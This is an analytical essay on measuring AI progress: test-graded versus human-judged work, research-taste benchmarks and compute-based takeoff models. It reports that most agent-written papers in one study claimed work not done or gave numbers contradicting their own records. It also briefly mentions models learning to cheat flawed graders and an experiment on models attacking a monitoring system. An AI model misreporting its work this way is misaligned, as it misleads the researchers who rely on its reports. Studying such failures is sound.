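Attempts that passed the tests had roughly as many problems outside the main functionality as those that failed, so passing was a poor guide to the quality of the rest of the work. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing attempt, about a third of the time the original developer took to do the whole task.

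The tasks were not unusually hard when graded by automatic tests. METR had estimated the same model's time horizon at about an hour. With METR's usual slope, that predicts success on about 44% of tasks lasting 1.3 hours, close to the 38% it observed. The difference came from the grading. Even an ordinary software task has parts that a program can't check, and a time horizon based on tests leaves them out.

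The size of the difference is much less certain. Even if a third of test-passing attempts were good enough to accept, a sample of four would contain none of them about a fifth of the time. METR roughly estimated the repair times without asking the projects' developers. Both projects also have stricter standards than most software, and METR used a basic agent that it had done little to tune.

Testing a single model can't show whether models are improving over time, and all-or-nothing grading can hide improvement. Suppose a task has five independent requirements. A model that meets each one 60% of the time will meet all five on 8% of attempts. If it improves to 90% on each, it will meet all five on 59%. METR thought models might be improving at documentation and code quality about as quickly as at the main function, while still lagging on the first two.

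Later evidence suggests that some of the gap has closed. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the submissions that had passed the SWE-bench coding tests, for poor code quality or for breaking a project's conventions. Acceptance of half is far better than the earlier none out of four, but the two results come from different sets of tasks, so the difference doesn't measure the rate of improvement. With half of passing submissions rejected, a success rate based on tests could still be twice the rate of usable work.

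### Very long tasks that are easy to check

Models have done better on easily checked tasks than even a close observer expected. In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that 50% time horizons were about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than on METR's tasks. He had expected a factor of 4, and thought more than 100 was plausible. He put the horizon on the easily checked tasks between a month and several years.

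In 2025, METR's horizon doubled about every three and a half months. At that pace, a factor of 4 is a lead of seven months and a factor of 20 is a lead of fifteen months. A forecaster who applied Greenblatt's original correction to METR's number would have expected these abilities about eight months too late.

Greenblatt based the estimate on his own trials and judgement. Besides his two large software projects, he had seen other demonstrations, including a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely on its own. Nobody had timed people on a representative set of such projects, so the factor of 20 compares METR's measurements with informed guesses. It also applies only to a 50% success rate, and Greenblatt thought the horizon for 90% success was far shorter.

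Greenblatt also argued that beyond some point each doubling of the horizon should be easier than the one before, because a model that can notice and repair its own mistakes can in principle keep going indefinitely. Mistakes are easier to notice on tasks that are easy to check, so models would reach that point sooner on them. If he is right, the lead on these tasks will keep growing, and no fixed correction will work for long.

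A commenter on Greenblatt's post proposed that these tasks are easy to split up and delegate. For example, if the job is to rewrite a program so that it passes a set of existing tests, someone who doesn't know the wider project can pick one failing test, study how the original program behaves, fix that one fault and confirm that nothing else has broken. A large team could finish the project this way even if each member worked on it for only a few days. The commenter suggested measuring a task by the shortest stint per person that would still let such a team finish it. By that measure, the horizon might be a few days or a week, rather than the months or years Greenblatt estimated.

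METR's definition partly supports the commenter. It does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because different people could do them separately. Much of a large rewriting project may be divisible in the same way. The commenter also expected such a team to produce code that was hard to maintain and full of mistakes where the tests didn't cover it. Greenblatt, in his projects, and METR, in its reviews, found these problems in AI-written code.

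Greenblatt broadly agreed, and thought a horizon of a few days was quite likely under the commenter's definition. But he pointed out that a one-week horizon would mean much more under that definition than under METR's, because models that can do a week of work at a time and hand it over could complete very large projects.

The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If developers get these results by training on checkable tasks, more training should extend them to other kinds of checkable tasks. If the results depend on splitting the work up, models should do much worse on tasks that are easy to check but have to be designed as a whole. They should also do fairly well on some work that is hard to check but easy to divide, such as summarising ten thousand letters in an archive. Greenblatt's observation that software for many machines at once is harder for models fits the second explanation.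 The two are hard to separate in practice because good tests help make a project divisible, by letting someone work on one piece without understanding the rest.

### New ideas in mathematics and computer science

The best recent results in mathematics took more than routine labour divided into small pieces. In November 2026, a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859.

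In the same month, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. It runs in time proportional to the number of links and makes no random choices. Researchers had sought such an algorithm for decades. According to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case GPT-6.2 Astra. Their own contribution was to verify, simplify and clarify the argument.

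In Greenblatt's trials that spring, models had been poor at finding ideas even on a research task whose results were easy to check. The later models may be better. Mathematics may also suit them, because thinking about a proof requires no slow or expensive experiments. Either way, a takeoff model that treated verifiable work as only execution would underestimate the AI's abilities.

However, this work varies in how easily it can be checked. Earlier in 2026, the model Fable helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a statement about when a system of polynomial equations can be reversed. Anyone can check it by calculating one determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), noted that it was extremely quick to verify and very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. A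 new algorithm with a written proof is harder to check. Three specialists had to work through the argument for spanning trees, and a proof checker could have replaced them only after somebody had translated the argument into its formal language.

People also chose these problems long before any model worked on them. Generations of mathematicians had already judged the Riemann hypothesis important, so proving it does not show that a model could have recognised its importance. Published breakthroughs also leave out failed attempts, so they show what models can sometimes do but not how often they do it.

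### Work that people have to judge

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when Epoch AI tested six recent models on its own work, none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in any system meant to check itself.

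Under an all-or-nothing standard, a model can average 82% and still produce no acceptable results. A modest improvement may be enough for Fable 5.2 to meet the standard on many tasks, or the missing 18% may consist of the judgement that is hardest for models. The remarks about research tasks suggest the second.

The two leading models also differ by 17 points here, although their roughly equal ECI scores would have predicted similar performance. This is not a reversal in rank, however, and one organisation's tasks are a narrow sample. The gap may also reflect the type of work rather than how easily it can be checked. Much of Epoch AI's work consists of long tasks with tools, and Claude models have tended to do better on such tasks than their general capability predicts, including when the tasks are graded automatically.

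The Remote Labor Index gives a more favourable picture of judged work. Mazeika and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and people judged whether each result was at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%.

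A rough conversion puts this rise on the same scale as METR's trend. The odds of success rose 27-fold, from about 0.026 to 0.70. If the odds on freelance projects depend on length as they do on METR's software tasks, this increase equals about five and a half doublings of the time horizon in a little over a year, or one every two and a quarter months. By this calculation, human-judged freelance work improved faster than automatically graded software tasks, where the horizon took 3.6 months to double.

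That conclusion is fragile because nobody has established that the same slope applies to freelance projects. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, METR found no significant link between a job's price and whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. The result also depends heavily on one model. Anthropic reports about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which gives a doubling time of about three months. And if each project has five independent requirements, an increase in the success rate on each from 48% to 84% would produce the whole rise. Even so, the improvement is not small, and a forecaster who assumed in 2025 that models would stagnate on work graded by people would have been badly wrong.

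### Whether the gap is widening

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Performance is clearly rising on both, but the gap can still widen if performance on verifiable tasks rises faster. Whether that has happened depends on which open-ended tasks one looks at.

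The best support for the claim comes from AI companies' internal data. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original collection. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used ECI scores to estimate METR-style time horizons, at 80% success, for the models in OpenAI's and Google's internal data. The estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the horizon on Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated trend.

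The ratios are unreliable because one side of each comparison is extrapolated from an index, and they depend heavily on the choice of model. When Naam instead used an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best available performance on 1 September, the ratios rose to 133 and 177, implying internal horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

Impossible tasks could also shorten the internal horizons, an objection that Naam addresses. If 15% of the tasks employees assign can't be done, perhaps because necessary information is missing, a model must succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. That requires odds of 16 to 1 on those tasks, instead of 4 to 1. With METR's usual slope, this makes the measured horizon about five times shorter.

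If the share of impossible tasks stays the same, that factor of five does too, so it can't explain why the internal horizon grew more slowly. The slow growth is therefore better evidence for a widening gap than any of the ratios. But employees may also assign harder or vaguer tasks as models improve, which would make the horizon rise slowly even if the models were improving quickly. Four months of data from one company aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

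In the spring, Greenblatt's impression was that the horizon on randomly chosen internal tasks was only two or three times shorter than on METR's collection, and he did not think the gap was growing rapidly. He and Naam disagree partly because he was considering a 50% success rate and Naam 80%. If models complete the core of most tasks but often get some detail wrong, the gap will look far larger at 80%. METR found a similar pattern when it reviewed code by hand.

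Greenblatt expected judgement to improve more slowly. He thinks it comes mostly from pretraining, or from reinforcement learning in the relevant field, and that pretraining advances perhaps two to three times more slowly than AI overall. If software horizons grow tenfold in a year and the horizon for judgement-heavy work takes 2.5 times as long to double, the second horizon grows about 2.5-fold and the ratio between them quadruples each year. No one has measured a horizon for judgement-heavy work, but a divergence like this would justify a separate track.

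The Remote Labor Index is evidence against applying that picture to all work that people grade. A freelance client's brief specifies what to produce and what a good result would look like. Epoch AI's research tasks and METR's evaluation-design task leave more of those decisions to the model, and the best models still fall short on them. The chasm that Kapoor and colleagues describe is most plausible for work in which deciding what to do is a large part of the job. A single correction for all hard-to-verify work would therefore probably underestimate models on freelance projects and overestimate them on research.

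## Tests of research judgement

AI research includes both work that is easy to check and work that is hard to check. How far AI can automate this research therefore depends partly on how well models judge the work that is hard to check. Several groups tested that judgement directly in 2026, and their results seem to conflict.

### Dividing AI research by how easily it can be checked

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research sorted the work of an AI company by how easily and cheaply someone can check the result.

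| Work | How someone could check it |
|---|---|
| Writing a fast version of a precisely specified experiment | Compare it at small scale with a slow version known to be correct |
| Building well-specified internal tools | Run tests |
| Improving prompts, or the software that manages a model's work | Run a cheap benchmark |
| Building training environments, collecting data | In doubt |
| Speeding up full-scale training runs | Run expensive experiments |
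| Choosing, designing and interpreting experiments | Rely on skilled judgement |

He thinks most research at AI companies belongs in the last two rows. Cost matters there as much as difficulty. For example, engineers might let the chips in a training run wait less for one another, so that some work with slightly outdated weights. Anyone can tell whether the finished model is worse, but only after paying for the run.

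Training environments, the practice problems and automatic graders used in reinforcement learning, are harder to classify. Models can write them in bulk, but it is hard to tell whether an environment rewards the right thing. It is also unclear how much harm flawed environments do. Models could take over most of this work soon if a developer can tolerate many bad environments, but if a few bad ones teach a model to cheat, someone with good judgement has to inspect them all.

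When Greenblatt tried to automate small safety research projects, poor judgement was the biggest obstacle. The models made somewhat bad choices, or rated results as good when they weren't. He often compensated by making them do the work much more thoroughly, which added a lot of low-value effort. That is practical only when experiments use few resources. In spring 2026 he thought models were at least several years from matching top experts at getting results from expensive resources. But he believed much current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, for which fast engineers with mediocre taste would be very useful.

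### TASTE

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) presents a test for the last row of the table. The benchmark, which Anthropic released in August 2026, has 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. A model has to identify which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. Safety research suits such a test because many of its questions concern future systems, so nobody can look up the answers.

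The team started from 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to Anthropic's fellowship programme. It used Claude Opus 4.6 to infer what questions might have prompted them, and added some questions of its own. The model then wrote new proposals, and the team kept three for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored these from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time safety researcher). Four of them scored each proposal independently, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

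Before discussion, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the opposite pair only 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement reached 68% for judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues kept only strongly confident judgements with a gap of at least two points between the scores, and limited how often any one proposal could appear. They estimate that other researchers agree with the resulting labels 77% of the time.

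| | All 92 pairs | 74 pairs answering different questions | 18 pairs answering the same question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 77% | 76% | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% | 69% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 52% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 49% | 28% |

(For the models, the first column averages over runs with and without the original question in view. The other two columns come from runs with it in view.)

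Fable 5 did best of the 19 models. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on tests of long tasks with tools, but here they scored at about chance level.

Some of the gap comes from how models weigh a proposal's merits. Baig and colleagues also asked models which proposal in each pair was more important, more feasible or newer. Opus 5's preferences closely followed its own ratings of importance (a correlation of 0.83), but those ratings were almost unrelated to the researchers' choices (0.07). Its ratings of novelty matched the researchers' choices better (0.39), but its own preferences leaned slightly against novelty (−0.22). The model could often recognise the novelty that researchers valued, but didn't favour proposals for it. This may reflect poor judgement or a different opinion about what matters.

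### Objections to the comparison with people

With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The 19 scores average 52%, with a standard deviation of about 5 points. Guessing would produce almost the same spread, and the best of 19 guessers would score about 60%. TASTE is therefore decent evidence that models as a group did badly, but it can't rank them. Fable 5's result is more credible than this arithmetic suggests, because its score rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer.

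The human figure is uncertain too. Four proposals appear ten times each. Excluding them, researchers agree with the labels about 70% of the time and Fable 5 agrees 62% of the time, which narrows the gap from 17 points to 8. One researcher also supplied about 40% of the labels.

A reader of the study objected that it compared models working alone with researchers who had discussed the proposals. The objection is fair because people agreed clearly more often than chance only after discussion. A reasoning model can work through opposing arguments at length, but of the five models in the main comparison, only Fable 5 improved with more reasoning in both versions of the test.

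The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models judged only from the text they were given. A researcher choosing a project for the next four months would at least search for earlier work.

Fable 5 scored 69% on pairs of proposals answering different questions, close to the researchers' 76%. It struggled mostly with pairs answering the same question, where models tended to prefer the proposal that answered it more directly, although the instructions said to judge the idea itself. Hiding the question raised Fable 5's score on those pairs from 31% to 47%, but lowered its score on the different-question pairs from 69% to 61%.

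Opus 5's score also depended on the wording of the question. It scored 51% when asked to predict a particular researcher's rating and 62% when asked for its own judgement. The higher score casts doubt on describing the model as "near chance", but it isn't strong evidence that Opus 5 has good taste, because Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, also scored 62% with the second wording.

### Choosing experiments with measurable results

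Also in August 2026, P-Zero Research reported preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research tasks with measurable outcomes. *TasteVal* (2026), which appears to be the published version of this evaluation, compares how well AI systems and human experts choose experiments. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) cites an estimate from P-Zero that AI has overtaken human experts at directing its own research. By this measure, that ability had been doubling every three months since the end of 2025.

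To separate skill at choosing experiments from skill at programming them, *TasteVal* has a model or a person propose experiments and a different coder carry them out on a limited compute budget. The result is a compute multiplier, which is higher for a researcher who gets more from the same budget.

Predicting results should help models direct research, because a researcher who already knows how an experiment will turn out can use the compute for another. Models have improved at this only slowly. Their error in predicting the scores of experiments from these runs fell by about 0.05 a year from GPT-4 Turbo onwards, while always predicting the best score so far would give an error of 0.561. If models' overall ability to direct research doubles every few months, most of the gain probably comes from something other than better prediction, such as making better use of each result as it arrives.

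Records of past experiments make models much better at predicting which experiments will work best. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) gave models access to lessons from more than 2,600 experiments, which had used over 171,000 hours of advanced chip time. In one case, lessons from three other training projects reduced the loss from picking the wrong experiment by 78%. Adding such lessons could improve a model's ranking of experiments more than switching to a different model or letting it reason for longer.

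### How both results can hold

Opus 5 matched experts in P-Zero's evaluation but was near chance in TASTE. The simplest explanation is that research judgement is partly a different skill when outcomes can be measured. In that case, a model gets a score after each experiment and can change course. Developers can also train it on thousands of earlier experiments with known results. In TASTE, it makes one choice, gets no feedback, and has no comparable record to learn from.

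One TASTE proposal would test whether a model attacks a monitoring system more successfully after working inside it. The experiment would produce a number, which a model might learn to predict. The researchers also had to judge whether the result would help make future AI safe, which they couldn't learn from running the experiment.

One of TASTE's authors expects developers to build more tests of measurable taste and train models on them, because such tests are easier to scale than those based on human preferences. It is uncertain how much of the resulting skill would transfer to questions without measurable outcomes. This is Toner's second question, applied to the ability that matters most for automating research.

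However, the two evaluations also cover different fields, and P-Zero compared models with experts on results while TASTE compared them with experts on opinions. An unusual but sound opinion would do well in P-Zero and badly in TASTE. Given TASTE's margin of error, Opus 5's true score could also be about 60%, which would make the contrast milder. Carrying out a sample of the TASTE proposals would show whether the ones researchers preferred lead to more useful findings.

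P-Zero's result also doesn't overturn Greenblatt's estimate of several years. He was comparing models with top experts who run very expensive experiments, and outside evaluators can't afford to run many of those.

### Judging ideas against citations and reviews

Other tests check models' judgements against how real papers were later received. TastyBench, which Baig and colleagues cite as an earlier measure of research taste, took 38 papers from early 2024 that proposed better reinforcement learning methods and ranked them by how quickly they gathered citations. Models saw a short statement of each paper's core idea and compared the papers in pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at predicting the ranking, and giving them summaries of 300 to 400 words barely helped.

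That result is weak evidence that the models have poor research taste, because the test had no human comparison and a paper's citations depend on much besides its core idea. General models did far better in Tong and colleagues' later work on citations, where the models were given whole abstracts.

In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a narrower judgement: whether a planned experiment could properly test its hypothesis. They took 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and removed the results. They labelled the proposals sound or unsound using reviewers' soundness scores, where the reviewers broadly agreed. On average, 12 models approved 92% of the sound proposals but also 74% of the unsound ones. A research agent that approved unsound proposals this often would waste a lot of compute on experiments that couldn't support its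 conclusions.

When a stricter prompt told models to reject any proposal that wasn't clearly strong, approval fell to 20% for unsound proposals and to 36% for sound ones. If we score each model by averaging the share of sound proposals it accepts and the share of unsound ones it rejects, guessing gives 50%. The models averaged 59% with the ordinary prompt and 58% with the strict one, so the strict prompt did not make them better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones.

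The reviewers had read the full papers, including the results, so some flaws may not have been visible in the proposals. Ho, Liu and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals without the results. The models still approved 65% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound.

A third approach compares the ideas models propose with the research people later do. *IdeaTaste* (2026) collected more than 90,000 proposals from six models and compared them with papers published later in the same areas. The models fell well short of human research communities, and generating up to 17 times as many proposals didn't close the gap. The models were better at finding the directions a community would take than at turning those directions into the concrete approaches it pursued. However, a proposal that nobody followed up may still have been good.

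People reading proposals quickly may not be reliable judges either. In December 2025 the TASTE team entered two proposals written by a language model, chosen from a batch of 40, in the real selection round for Anthropic's fellowship. One came 37th out of 74 and the other last. None of the selectors noticed that a model had written them.

### Open-ended research projects

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested judgement over a whole project. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. The agent had six days for each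 question, with $3,000 of model usage and rented graphics processors. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded its work as conference reviewers would.

They scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas. The agents' judgement failed once the work was under way. On the first question, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. On the second, it ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, using small or artificial tests, and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Both runs ended with more than half the model budget unspent.

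The agents also had access to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the authors later raised. But the reviewers listed the serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Neither agent used the remaining time to start again with a new approach. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the agent used up its budget in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes.

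Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own ways to answer the questions. The agents had to produce a paper, which may have pushed them towards writing up negative results. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They published the reviews and, where they could, the logs, so others can check their reading of the failures.

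*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test that included newer models. Ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up must meet. In about half the projects, the agent had to decide what experiment would answer the question. Nine agents produced 135 papers. None met all the conditions, and 114 failed a check for honesty, most often because the paper claimed work the agent hadn't done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own records. Kirgis and colleagues had looked for this kind of deception and found no significant case in the final papers they examined.

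Requiring the agents to meet every condition is severe, but they had been told what the conditions were. Their failures were therefore partly failures of care and honesty rather than taste. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) also answers no, based on early evidence from an Epoch AI test called InnovationEval.

The tests differ on which part of judgement is weakest. In political economy, Hall and Myers found that the newest models design better studies than the published work of a leading scholar but mostly fail to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* found nearly the reverse in the fields it covered. Political economists have fairly settled standards for a convincing study, which may make design easier to learn there. *rTaste* (2026) tested a third part, choosing among small first experiments before running any. It found no evidence that the agent's final choice was better than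 the first experiment it had written down. A single track for research taste might therefore hide some of the same unevenness as a single number for capability.

### Progress that pass-or-fail grading can hide

Most of these results describe models at one point in time, and a model that fails today may still be much closer to succeeding than its predecessors were. The clearest example is the replication task described earlier, in which 12 models tried to reproduce an experiment from an AI safety paper. In that experiment, two programs debate which digit an image shows, and one of them is lying. They take turns choosing which pixels to show a small network, which judges the debate from only six pixels.

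GPT-4 built neither the judge nor the game correctly. The reasoning model o1 produced the first real debate, in one of its three attempts. Attempts by GPT-4.1 and o3 looked mostly right but contained small errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the liar help its opponent. From GPT-5 onwards, most attempts worked. A pass-or-fail grade would have hidden nearly all of the progress before GPT-5.

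According to the write-up of that exercise, the same may be happening with research ideas. A researcher who asks each new model for ideas and rejects them all will conclude that nothing has changed, even if each set comes closer to being useful. In 2023 the task would also have looked unsuitable for automatic rewards, since no attempt got far enough for a grader to tell good attempts from bad ones. Some kinds of research judgement may look impossible to train today for the same reason.

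This is a good reason to distrust a flat record, but it isn't evidence of growth. The replication task had a known answer, and someone could write down 14 things a correct program must do. Nobody has a comparable list for a good research direction, and progress in writing code doesn't show that judgement improves in the same way.

The tests that allow partial credit give the idea some support. On SoundnessBench, the average of the two rates rose from 52% for GPT-4o to 70% for GPT-5.4, and from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 61% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In Lee and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6 Sol passed the honesty check on 6 of 15 papers and GPT-6 Astra on 11, while Claude Opus 5 passed on none and Opus 5.5 on 4. The headline result of zero successes does not show these gains, but they concern honest reporting, which a grader can check against an agent's records. GPT-6 Astra was also the grader, so its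 own score may be too high.

TASTE shows no clear trend between October 2025 and July 2026. The small number of proposal pairs could be the reason. A real improvement of five points would fall within the ten-point margin of error, and a test would need roughly 900 pairs to detect it with any confidence. Pass-or-fail grading can't explain the lack of a trend, because a model with slightly better taste should pick the preferred proposal slightly more often.

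## How takeoff models turn one number into research automation

Researchers disagree about how good AI is at research judgement, but anyone who builds a takeoff model has to quantify it. Modellers mostly project a capability variable, usually effective compute, and then convert it into the share of research that AI can do. The conversion can allow for AI being much better at some tasks than at others. It is harder to allow for changes in AI's relative strengths, which would occur if reasoning training improved some abilities more than others.

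### A threshold for every task

Davidson's model represents AI capability as the effective compute of the largest training run. AI can perform a cognitive task once effective compute passes that task's threshold. In the best-guess scenario, AI trained with the equivalent of 10³² operations using 2020 algorithms can do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI trained with the equivalent of 10³⁶ can do them all. Davidson interpolates between these two points.

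The share of tasks automated then determines how fast research goes. If AI takes over half the tasks in a field, people can move to the other half, which doubles the human effort on each remaining task. Output rises further if AI does much more work on its half, but the human half limits the gain. With Davidson's guess about the strength of this bottleneck, automating 50% of tasks multiplies output by between 2 and 8, and automating 75% by between 4 and about 60. Faster research raises effective compute, so AI reaches the next thresholds sooner.

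The thresholds can be far apart, so AI may master some tasks long before others, but the order never changes. Suppose debugging has a threshold of 10³² and choosing experiments has one of 10³⁵. Any AI that can choose experiments can also debug. Two AIs with the same effective compute can do the same tasks, even if one developer relied mainly on pretraining and the other on reinforcement learning. One AI therefore can't beat another at debugging but lose to it at choosing experiments, a pattern that would reveal a second dimension of capability.

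Davidson gives tasks in hardware and software research lower thresholds than tasks in the wider economy, partly because there is so much code to train on. This produces two schedules of automation, but both depend on the same number.

Davidson was aware of the unevenness. His shorter piece, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), lists features that make a task suit AI. These include being similar to text prediction, having plentiful training data, and having answers that are easier to check than to produce. In the model, these features affect only one parameter, the gap between the 20% and 100% thresholds.

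Davidson's evidence on the size of that gap was mixed. Comparisons of brain size and ability, among people and between people and chimpanzees, suggested it might be only about 100-fold. Davidson pointed out that these comparisons assume a "one-dimensional spectrum" of intelligence. Trends in language models suggested a wider gap. Some benchmarks looked likely to need about 10,000 times as much compute as others, and Davidson expected tasks in real jobs to vary more than benchmarks do.

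The size of the gap affects the results considerably. If the threshold for full automation stays the same, a wider gap makes takeoff slower but brings full automation earlier, because AI starts helping with research sooner. However, the gap is constant within a simulation. If reasoning training lowered the thresholds for mathematics and code in 2024 but not the threshold for research judgement, a forecaster would have to stop the simulation and widen the gap by hand. A set of slides on the framework, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, lists among the framework's limitations the assumption that capability is training compute times algorithm quality.

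Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which connects AI development to a model of the whole economy, uses the same approach and gives a formula for the conversion:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log C₀) / (log T − log C₀)

Here f is the share of tasks that AI can do, and f₀ is that share at the start. C is effective compute, C₀ is the level at which further automation begins, and T is the level at which AI can do every task. Suppose f₀ is 10%, C₀ is 10³² and T is 10³⁶. When C reaches 10³⁴, halfway between C₀ and T on a logarithmic scale, f is 55%. Each task has a number between 0 and 1 according to its difficulty, so a share of 55% always means the tasks numbered from 0 to 0.55.

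In GATE, developers can also make up for a smaller training run by using more compute while the AI works, which extends automation further along the same list of tasks. But longer thinking seems to help most where a model can check its own results, which would change the order of the list. The order matters because GATE treats tasks as complements. Plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of another, so the last tasks on the list limit total output.

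GATE can use any function from compute to automation, but a different function of compute would change only when AI automates each task, not the order. Epoch AI acknowledges in *GATE* that the framework reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension and that tasks differ in several ways at once. Calibration doesn't fix this, because it sets f₀ to match the current share of world output spent on compute, which doesn't show which tasks AI is good at. In its guide to the model, Epoch AI recommends GATE mainly for studying the broad dynamics of automation and calls its numerical predictions much less reliable.

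### Two skills driven by one number

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 also uses effective compute as its capability variable, and it separates coding from research taste. As effective compute rises, AI takes over more coding tasks along an S-shaped curve. Coding labour and computer time together determine how many experiments a company can run, and research taste determines how much the company gains from each one. The model multiplies the number of experiments by the gain from each to get research effort, which improves the algorithms and so raises effective compute further.

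The first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. A later milestone is an AI researcher whose taste matches that of the best human. Three parameters determine how far apart the two are:

- the taste an AI has when it becomes an Automated Coder
- the slope, or how many standard deviations of human research taste AI gains as effective compute grows
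- the value of better taste, which the model first set so that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gains 3.7 times as much from each experiment as a median researcher

The 99.9th percentile is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so each standard deviation is worth a factor of about 1.5.

Suppose the Automated Coder has the taste of a median researcher, and taste rises by one standard deviation with each tenfold increase in effective compute. Matching the best human's taste then takes about 1,300 times as much effective compute. If taste rises half as fast, it takes about 1.6 million times as much. Faster coding speeds up this progress less and less, because experiments also need computer time.

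Slower growth in taste also weakens the feedback loop. With compute and coding labour fixed, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, S, is proportional to S^(m − β). The exponent m is the number of times the value of taste doubles with each doubling of effective compute, and β measures how quickly further improvements become harder to find. If m is greater than β, better taste alone is enough to make progress accelerate. This happened in 38% of the simulations.

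Each doubling of research productivity takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before. With the model's median parameters, that factor was 1.2, so progress from taste alone would slow gradually. If taste improved half as fast, the factor would be about 2.9, and the fourth doubling would take 24 times as long as the first, compared with 1.7 times at the median. This calculation leaves out growth in compute, which would reduce the slowdown.

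The model therefore has two skills, coding automation and AI taste, but in any one simulation both are fixed functions of effective compute, so a forecaster who knows one can calculate the other. Taste can lag far behind coding, but the lag can't depend on whether the latest gains came from pretraining or from reinforcement learning. The model thus assumes from the start one of the cases in which a single number is enough.

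Each simulation draws new parameters, which could have made up for some of this. But the modellers correlated the parameters for coding with those for taste, so when coding improves quickly in a simulation, taste tends to as well. If reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is responsible for the fast progress in coding, the model should give more weight to cases where coding improves quickly and taste improves slowly.

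The data behind the two skills also differ in quality. The modellers extrapolated METR's time horizons to estimate the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder. They estimated the slope of taste from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on various other measures. That was reasonable when nobody had measured taste directly, but it assumes that taste behaves like abilities that are easier to score.

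One critic proposed instead that research taste is a stock of experience. Researchers build it up by seeing how experiments turn out, and it loses value as the field moves into unfamiliar territory. AI taste would then depend on both effective compute and the number of relevant experiments a system had learned from, so the takeoff model would need a second input. This account fits fairly well with the large gains AI models made when they had access to lessons from thousands of earlier experiments.

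### One fraction for all of AI research

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa published a version with eight in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It consists of two equations:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

The first equation gives the speed at which algorithms improve. The second gives the share of AI research tasks that AI can do.

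| Symbol | Meaning | Kwa's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| S | Efficiency of algorithms | Growing fivefold a year in January 2026 |
| S′ | Rate at which S increases | Calculated |
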